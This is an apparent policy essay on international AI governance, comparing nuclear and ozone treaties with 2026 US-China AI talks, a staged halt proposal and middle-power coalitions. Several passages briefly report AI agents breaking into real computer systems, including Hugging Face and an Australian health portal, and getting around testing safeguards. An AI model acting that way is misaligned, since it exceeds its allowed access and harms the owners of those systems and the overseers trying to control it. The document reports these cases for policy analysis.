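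It is harder to show that the partial ban caused the delay. The dispute over inspections was already years old in 1963, so the realistic alternative was probably no treaty. Inspections were also not the only obstacle. In talks from 1977 to 1980, the Soviet Union accepted the idea of voluntary inspections and seismic stations on its territory, but the three governments still failed to conclude a full ban. American weapons laboratories and military chiefs wanted to continue testing, and relations with Moscow collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

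At a 1991 conference, some parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty tried to extend it to underground tests. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain opposed this one. States did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. This history supports the fear that a first step can ease public pressure for further steps, but it does not show that the world would have been better off without the treaty.

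### A few states first

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom studied gradual admission in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, states differ in how deeply they want to cooperate. If they all start an organisation together, the reluctant states limit how much cooperation its rules require. If the keenest states start alone and admit the others later, the organisation can end up with the same members and more demanding rules.

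For example, suppose five states would ideally cut a pollutant by 50%, 45%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If all five set the rule together by majority vote, they will probably settle on the middle figure of 30%. If the two states that want the largest cuts instead begin with a 45% cut, and require four votes out of five to change it once the others have joined, the three newcomers cannot lower the figure by themselves.

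Each newcomer must still prefer joining on those terms to staying outside. When Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973, it accepted a farm policy it disliked because it wanted access to the common market. But in the ten-state example, a fifth state would lose by joining an agreement of four, because it already benefits from the others' restraint. If a strong competitor stayed outside, the four could not even start their agreement.

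Gradual admission suits AI agreements whose benefits members can keep to themselves, such as access to chips or safety test results. It suits a training ceiling much less well, because outsiders benefit too.

### Obligations that grow by date

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person meet its limits ten years later than other countries. Richer countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996, except for a few essential uses. The developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

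Under the Montreal Protocol, governments did not have to agree again when each phase-out date arrived. A country that wanted to stop halfway would have had to break the treaty or leave it, whereas the nuclear powers could avoid a full test ban after 1963 by failing to agree on one. China closed five of its six remaining CFC plants in 2007, more than two years early, with money from the protocol's fund.

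The Montreal Protocol's grace period for developing countries had drawbacks. The parties based each developing country's allowance partly on its average consumption in 1995–97, years after the protocol took effect, so a country could get a larger allowance by using more CFCs in those years. Smugglers also carried CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, partly from countries that could still make them legally. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, after the final deadline for ending production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

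A ten-year delay would defeat the purpose of a training ceiling, but phased deadlines could work well for disclosure. For example, governments could declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, those with more than 10,000 in the second and those with more than 1,000 in the third. Satellites can find most large sites, so other governments could check the early declarations before they had to rely on inspectors and sales records for the small ones. Drafters would also need to avoid the protocol's mistake with allowances. If a state's permitted number of chips depended on how many it owned at some future date, it would have a reason to buy as many as possible before then.

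### Obligations triggered by another state's action

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove similar weapons from its ships. He committed to these cuts without requiring a Soviet promise in return, and invited Moscow to match them. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and suspended Soviet nuclear tests for a year. By contrast, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two presidents signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

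Bush could move first at little risk. The Soviet Union's military alliance in eastern Europe had dissolved, so nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose. The United States also kept some of the naval warheads in storage and could return them to ships if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate.

The two sides moved quickly by forgoing verification. Neither could inspect the other's cuts, and nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many short-range warheads it destroyed. Both governments have since moved back towards such weapons, and no treaty forbids the steps they have taken. Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing some in Belarus, and the United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

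Gorbachev's temporary suspension of nuclear testing had a more lasting effect, making it easier for other governments to take further steps. France and the United States suspended their own tests in 1992, and formal talks on a complete ban began in 1994.

The United States could pause its largest training runs for a month and extend the pause only if China did the same. An escalator clause uses a similar trigger, but to loosen a limit rather than tighten it. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a one-month pause would use up about a sixth of the American lead. China would also need evidence that the pause was real, and outsiders still have no reliable way to see what a data centre is running.

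### The US-China talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have started with easy subjects. Their earlier dialogue, which met in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president. According to Asia Society, this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it without institutions that had both the technical skill and the authority to deal with advanced models.

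Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society examined the plans that summer. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said officials expected to meet before Xi's visit to Washington. They may have met, since both governments later called the session planned for November the "next" exchange.

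During Xi's visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists these together as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The ministry also says the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

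On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then reported that they had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions.

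The two governments' accounts agree closely on September but not on the other meetings.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A new intergovernmental dialogue on AI | No matching statement by mid-2026 |
| Washington, September | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents |
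| Shenzhen, November | Closer coordination on safety risks; AI must always remain under human control | Humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

The US and China disagree even on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but China's list uses "AI" throughout.

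The difference over Shenzhen matters more. Global Times, relying on the state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi's remarks on human control but mentioned no agreement about military decisions. Xi had used nearly the same words about AI in general at the White House in September, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He may therefore have been repeating an old position that Bessent took for a new military commitment. Or he may have accepted the military point in private and not wanted to publish it. Either way, China has made no public promise about military decisions that other governments could hold it to.

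Bessent counted the understanding among the trip's major achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. But neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Like the 1963 test ban, this is an easy subject to agree on, but it is harder to verify. The nuclear powers chose to ban tests that they could detect from a distance, whereas no satellite can show whether an officer considered a computer's advice or simply approved it.

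Trump also told Fox News he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He would probably reject a low training ceiling on those grounds.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The published texts do not define an incident, and experts disagree about what should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

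The choice of trigger could have mattered in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing, but Chan's might not have unless officials considered the damage serious. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health portals. That breach would not meet Triolo's test because the computers were in neither the United States nor China.

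The governments have not announced who will staff the channel either. Triolo suggested technical specialists at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. But Asia Society points out that the bodies that understand the models often lack the power to act. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the government, yet it cannot stop a company from releasing one. In China, several ministries share authority over AI, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the most dangerous models.

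Governments would also need to require their own companies to report incidents to them. Lee and Hedlin note that the White House accord on AI, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, sets no deadlines for reporting and does not require companies to inform regulators. A new federal task force is designing a reporting system but cannot require companies to use it.

In his 10 November remarks, Bessent did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen summit brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. By early December, neither government had announced a reporting threshold or a start date, and it was unclear whether officials had held their separate November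 session.

As of early December, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. If so, the channel would be the last step in the sequence. It is too early to tell whether these announcements have reduced the pressure for further commitments, as the 1963 treaty may have done. So far they have removed less of the danger than that treaty did, because a warning comes only after something has gone wrong.

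### "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the two countries should not make binding agreements their immediate goal. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

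In talks, the governments could share ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. They could also learn enough about each other's safeguards to stop assuming the other has none. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks detailed questions would reveal whether the other side had seriously studied a risk.

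Sharing test methods can also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan would accept some of this, and would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The percentages are illustrative, and there is no common scale for measuring safety and capability. Where the technical details seem too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

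A refusal would do little damage under this plan. If China left the talks, the United States would lose information but could keep testing its own models. China has already required companies to register and test many models without an agreement with the United States, though its early rules were mainly about controlling information online.

The plan's weakness is that each country does only what it already considers worthwhile, so the cooperation has little depth in the sense used earlier. It could reduce racing that stems from ignorance on both sides, but not racing that occurs because each side correctly expects an advantage from moving faster. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

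He also rejects trading safety measures for looser American controls on chips, because he thinks half-hearted concessions will not produce real safety work. That argument is convincing for research, where officials can pretend to make an effort, but less so for limits that outsiders can check. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid China to close CFC plants, and inspectors did not need to know whether the government had closed them out of conviction. A government could similarly earn access to chips by declaring its data centres.

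### The six stages in MIRI's draft

Appendix C of the draft by Scher and colleagues describes a path from small bilateral steps to a worldwide halt. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and set no test for moving from one stage to the next. The third column therefore suggests evidence a cautious government might reasonably want.

| Stage | Commitment | Evidence for moving on | What a refusal would stop |
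|---|---|---|---|
| One | US-China declaration against certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; early tracking of chips | A published text that both governments interpret alike; chip counts that match intelligence estimates | The declaration, but not each country's own tracking and research |
| Two | Secure channels; yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres; notice of large training runs | Prompt warnings in real incidents; reports that match satellite images | The exchange of information between the two powers |
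| Three | Negotiations on limits; joint tests of ways to verify how chips are used | Tests that catch deliberately planted violations in both countries | Any limit that depends on those methods |
| Four | The full agreement, with its training ceiling and monitored chips | Few missing chips and no unresolved accusation of cheating | The whole halt, if the United States or China refuses; if a smaller state does, members would cut off its chips |
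| Five | Research on making superintelligence safe and managing its effects on society | Convincing proof that developers can control it, which nobody yet knows how to provide | Progress towards lifting the halt |
| Six | Development of superintelligence with the safeguards in place | None, because this is the last stage | Any lifting of the ceiling, since each power has a veto |

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to a channel like the one in Stage Two without completing Stage One. They had published no promise about AI cyberattacks. Frudd reported that Bessent blamed Chinese models for such attacks and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

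The order is sensible in that early stages prepare for later ones. Officials who had compared lists of data centres for two years would know where to send inspectors. Sheehan's exchanges could fit into the first two stages, so a government could support them without deciding whether to go further.

But the later stages demand far more than the early ones. The United States and China could complete the first two stages without training any fewer models. At Stage Four they would have to abandon their largest training runs and put their chips under inspection. Either could accept the warnings and disclosures for years and then refuse the ceiling on training runs, much as the nuclear powers stopped short of banning underground tests.

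Drafters could make that step smaller by borrowing from the Montreal Protocol. They could set the first ceiling above the largest existing training run and schedule lower ones in advance. A government could then avoid the next reduction only by breaking or leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues would probably consider the early ceilings too dangerous, because they want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research.

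They also warn that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. Time spent on the early stages would also weaken the ceiling, because algorithms would keep improving. Negotiators who took three years would need a much lower ceiling than they first planned, and a lower ceiling is harder to verify.

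## Agreements made without the holdout

If one government refuses even the first stage of an agreement, the states that want the agreement can write it on their own. States have done this for landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. Several of the most heavily armed countries stayed outside each treaty, so these cases show what willing states can change without them.

### How states leave a blocked forum

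In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished revising their rules on landmines. They settled for restrictions because states that wanted to keep the weapon could block a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within 14 months to sign a complete ban.

Only governments that endorsed the aim of banning anti-personnel landmines could take full part in writing the treaty. At the final talks in Oslo in 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, but the other governments refused, and it could not veto the text. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

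Norway copied the method after the CCW's parties declined in November 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Opponents had no vote at the final conference in Dublin in 2008, but they influenced the treaty. Several NATO members expected to fight alongside American forces, so the treaty lets parties join military operations with states that use cluster munitions.

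In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text of the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. Supporters of a treaty banning nuclear weapons went to the Assembly before there was a finished text. The Conference on Disarmament had produced no treaty since the test ban, so in December 2016 the Assembly called a separate conference that could decide by vote. That conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 with 122 votes in favour.

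None of the four treaties requires a specific state to ratify it before it takes effect, so no holdout could delay them the way nine states have delayed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | In force | Major powers outside | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | 40 | 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India | Yearly reports; parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission |
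| Cluster munitions (2008) | 30 | 2010 | United States, Russia, China, India | Yearly reports and requests for clarification; no inspections |
| Arms trade (2013) | 50 | 2014 | United States, Russia, India | Parties report their own exports and imports; no inspections |
| Nuclear prohibition (2017) | 50 | 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states | IAEA safeguards; parties have yet to name the body that would check disarmament |

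### What changed outside the treaties

Governments tend to ban weapons that are already losing favour, so a decline after a treaty may have other causes. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty banning them, and several other exporters soon followed. The legal trade had almost ended by the time the treaty took effect, though the treaty may have kept it from reviving.

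The number of countries that make landmines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen, according to the *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaigners. Most of those that stopped also joined the treaty, so they are poor evidence of its effect on outsiders. The *Monitor* still lists China, Russia and India as producers.

In 2014 President Obama announced that the United States, which had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, would follow its main requirements everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Trump dropped the policy in 2020 and Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Russia, which is also outside the treaty, has laid enormous minefields there since 2022. Adam Bower argues in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty changed what even states outside it considered acceptable. American policy partly supports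 him, but Russia's minefields suggest that the change matters least in a major war.

One effect of the cluster-munitions treaty is easier to isolate. The United States kept some of these weapons in Norway and Britain but removed them by the end of 2010, after both countries had joined the treaty. It still kept large stocks elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in the weapons does not explain the removal.

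The treaty's effect on production is less clear. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and blamed the difficulty of getting official approval for foreign sales. Congress had already restricted those sales in December 2007, after Norway had started the treaty talks but before states adopted the treaty. The United States still gave Ukraine cluster munitions from its old stocks in 2023, and both sides in that war have used them.

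The Arms Trade Treaty requires parties to refuse arms exports that they know would be used for genocide and certain other crimes, and to assess the risk of abuse in other cases. It does not ban any weapons. The United States signed it in 2013, never ratified it, and renounced its signature in 2019. China abstained in the 2013 vote to adopt the treaty but joined in 2020. Since each party judges its own exports, joining may have constrained China little.

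Global figures show no clear effect of the treaty on arms exports by states outside it. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the American share of major arms exports rose from 35% in 2015–19 to 43% in 2020–24. Russian exports fell by 64% between the same periods, but the war in Ukraine and sanctions explain the drop much better than the treaty, which Russia never joined.

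In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands, a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, to stop sending F-35 fighter parts to Israel, which has not ratified it. The court relied on both the treaty and European Union export rules. The parts belonged to the United States, which could supply Israel by other routes, so the order did more to change Dutch conduct than to limit Israel's access to the parts.

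The nuclear ban has had the least visible effect. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and about 15,000 in 2017. The total fell further after that, mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired, while China built more. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has attributed a cut to the treaty. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said in 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, but those companies depend on government contracts and kept making the weapons.

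In the two clearest cases, the outsider was using facilities inside members' borders (storage sites in Norway and Britain, and a parts warehouse in the Netherlands). The members could withdraw these without anyone else's consent. States that want rules on AI therefore need to know what the leading developers, and the governments behind them, cannot easily get elsewhere.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

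Twenty-two leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as governments gathered at the UN in New York. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the initiative. In the text on the Finnish president's website, the leaders cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. They also cite warnings from scientists and company executives that development could outpace governments' ability to manage the risks.

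The first signatories came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

The Call stayed open to other leaders, but it is unclear whether any have joined. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. One country may have signed overnight, or the count may include Finland twice.

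The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Britain's absence left the group without one of the most experienced government institutes for testing advanced models.

The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
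- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The first request leaves a gap, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can require testing by law. The leaders do not commit to passing such laws. They also set no deadline and do not define a serious incident or a capability threshold.

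Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors, and its Board can find a state in breach. The Call proposes only to explore a body that would "enable verification", which could mean inspecting data centres or just publishing methods that governments can choose to use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, but governments would still have to negotiate the institution's powers.

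The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed that the leaders also do not directly propose a slowdown. The omission probably made the text easier to sign, since a government can support testing and incident reports while encouraging its own companies to build larger models.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the leaders have misread the problem, because governments have lost control of AI companies, not of AI itself. He says a world agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could now enforce existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion. He wants prison for executives and fines in the billions for their companies.

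Spielkamp has a strong point about the European Union, whose AI Act is already in force. His proposal would do less for Kenya or Moldova, which have little power over a company in California. The proposal also depends on whether the American government, one of the absent powers, chooses to prosecute.

### Making market access conditional

LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers make access to their markets conditional on safety tests and audits. A foreign developer that refused would lose its customers in those countries.

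How much a group of states can demand depends on what its market is worth. Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion of its $40 billion in annual sales by leaving that market. It would accept tests and audits that cost $200 million, but it would probably reject a worldwide limit on its training runs if it expected the limit to cost $15 billion a year. Larger demands need larger penalties, as in Nordhaus's climate club.

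The European Union already sets conditions for access to its market. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for the company in this example, and can order a model off the market. The Act also applies in France, which did not sign the Call.

Such rules work best on models that companies want to sell. The break-ins that alarmed the leaders happened before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Anthropic's Claude breached three companies' systems during tests after a configuration error gave it internet access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent them. Auditors could cover this earlier stage only if developers had to let them examine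 their internal work as a condition of selling the finished model.

A market ban also does little about models whose developers publish the files for anyone to download. Washington might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, so the group would have to be willing to lose some exports to keep requiring safety tests.

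### Pooling testing capacity

Sharing the work of testing carries less risk of retaliation. Most of the Call's signatories could not hire enough specialists to test a frontier model for every serious danger. If one institute studied hacking and another studied biological weapons, each could use the other's results. As with incident reports, a few states can start without waiting for the rest.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute already develops tools for evaluating models, and OpenAI has cited its work in an article on safety standards, CNA reported. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said international cooperation had to be backed by practical work of this kind.

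Testers still need access to the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested giving independent evaluators employee-like access, but a company can withdraw a voluntary offer. Market rules could make that access compulsory, so pooled testing and market rules would work better together. Pooled tests would also give governments without AI companies their own evidence for checking an American or Chinese developer's claim that its model is safe.

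### Using the chip supply chain

In principle, the Dutch government, which signed the Call, could let ASML sell its machines only to chipmakers whose customers accept safety rules.

An embargo would be expensive because ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe and sells its most advanced machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to put pressure on the company. Factories could keep making chips with their existing machines, at least until those needed servicing by ASML, and developers would keep the chips they had bought. An embargo could therefore slow the growth of computing power over several years, but it could not stop a training run planned for next month.

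The Dutch have also shown no wish to use ASML in this way. They and the French strongly oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. Withholding machines over safety would sacrifice far more business than the bill would, including sales to factories that supply American companies.

European leaders' priorities suggest the same conclusion. On 3 December 2026, the French and Dutch leaders announced that eight large companies would work together to speed up Europe's AI development. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), Macron told the meeting in Paris that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, co-hosted the meeting, and Stubb and von der Leyen attended. All three had signed the Call. ASML and the French developer Mistral plan to build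 computing capacity for advanced models, and the companies want lighter regulation.

This is consistent with the Call, which sets no limit on development. But it suggests that the Call's signatories would be hard to recruit for a training ceiling, particularly one that applied to Mistral and not to American and Chinese companies.

### A coalition that controls more and asks for less

The strongest objection to all three approaches is that these states do not control the leading developers. They can make foreign companies do extra work to reach customers in their countries, but they cannot order OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop training a model.

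The states that signed the San Francisco Declaration have more of that control. The State Department lists them as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, VOA reported. Together they host most of the leading Western developers, the three leading makers of memory chips and many suppliers of chipmaking materials. The list does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands.

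The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI depends on. They will also set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They did not agree to test models or restrain their development.

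Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, but it is unclear whether they did. Ten days after the signing, a Chinese state newspaper still referred to the United States and nine partners.

That article, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The Chinese foreign ministry also objected to closed groups. The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure technology supply chains. The State Department says the initiative was not meant to isolate any country, but China has reason to doubt this because American controls already restrict its access to advanced chips.

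Pax Silica has attracted more governments than the Call. By August 2026, 25 countries had signed its founding declaration and 35 had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The statement is probably the June declaration described in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), whose signatories prefer pro-growth policies to strict regulation. Countries may find it easier to join an initiative that offers investment and access to technology than one that would impose new duties.

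Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration, which is possible because neither text requires anything the other forbids. These three could press for safety terms within the American group, for example by asking its security working group to record where advanced chips go. These records, first used to catch smugglers, could later help inspectors count chips. But China would be unlikely to trust records that its rivals created to keep chips away from it.

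### When a partial agreement helps

A government considering a partial agreement can start by assuming that the holdouts will never change their behavior. If its own people would still be better off under the rules, it can go ahead. For example, countries that cleared their minefields under the Mine Ban Treaty gained safe farmland even though Russia never joined.

If the rules are worthwhile only when outsiders change too, the members need something that those outsiders value more than refusing. In the ten-state example, a coalition of four loses 2 per member when the harm from a rival, L, is 4. If the coalition's market rules change outsiders' behavior in a way that benefits each member by 3, each member gains 1 overall and the agreement is worth having. If L is 25, each member loses 23, and no plausible market rule would make up for that.

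An agreement that fails both parts of this test restrains only cautious states. The table applies the test to four agreements that willing states might make on AI.

| Agreement | Worthwhile if outsiders never change? | What could change outsiders' conduct? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Call's signatories pool tests and incident reports | Yes; members learn about risks they all face | Little, but the agreement does not depend on it | Helps |
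| They require tests and audits before a model's sale | Partly; their own customers gain some protection | The value of their market | Helps while the conditions cost developers less than leaving would |
| They cap their own companies' training runs | Probably not; the largest runs take place elsewhere | Almost nothing, unless they also restrict sales or chip machinery | Restrains only the cautious |
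| Every state except China caps training | Only for a government that fears losing control of its own AI more than it fears a Chinese lead | Chip controls, which lose force as China makes more of its own | Likely to collapse if members regard China as a strong competitor |

A state can change its mind after joining an agreement, as Finland did with the landmine treaty. A coalition that pooled tests would survive a sudden advance by an outsider, and its members would have more reason to share what they knew. The same advance could end a training ceiling within weeks, because each member would see the outsider's lead growing while its own chips sat idle.
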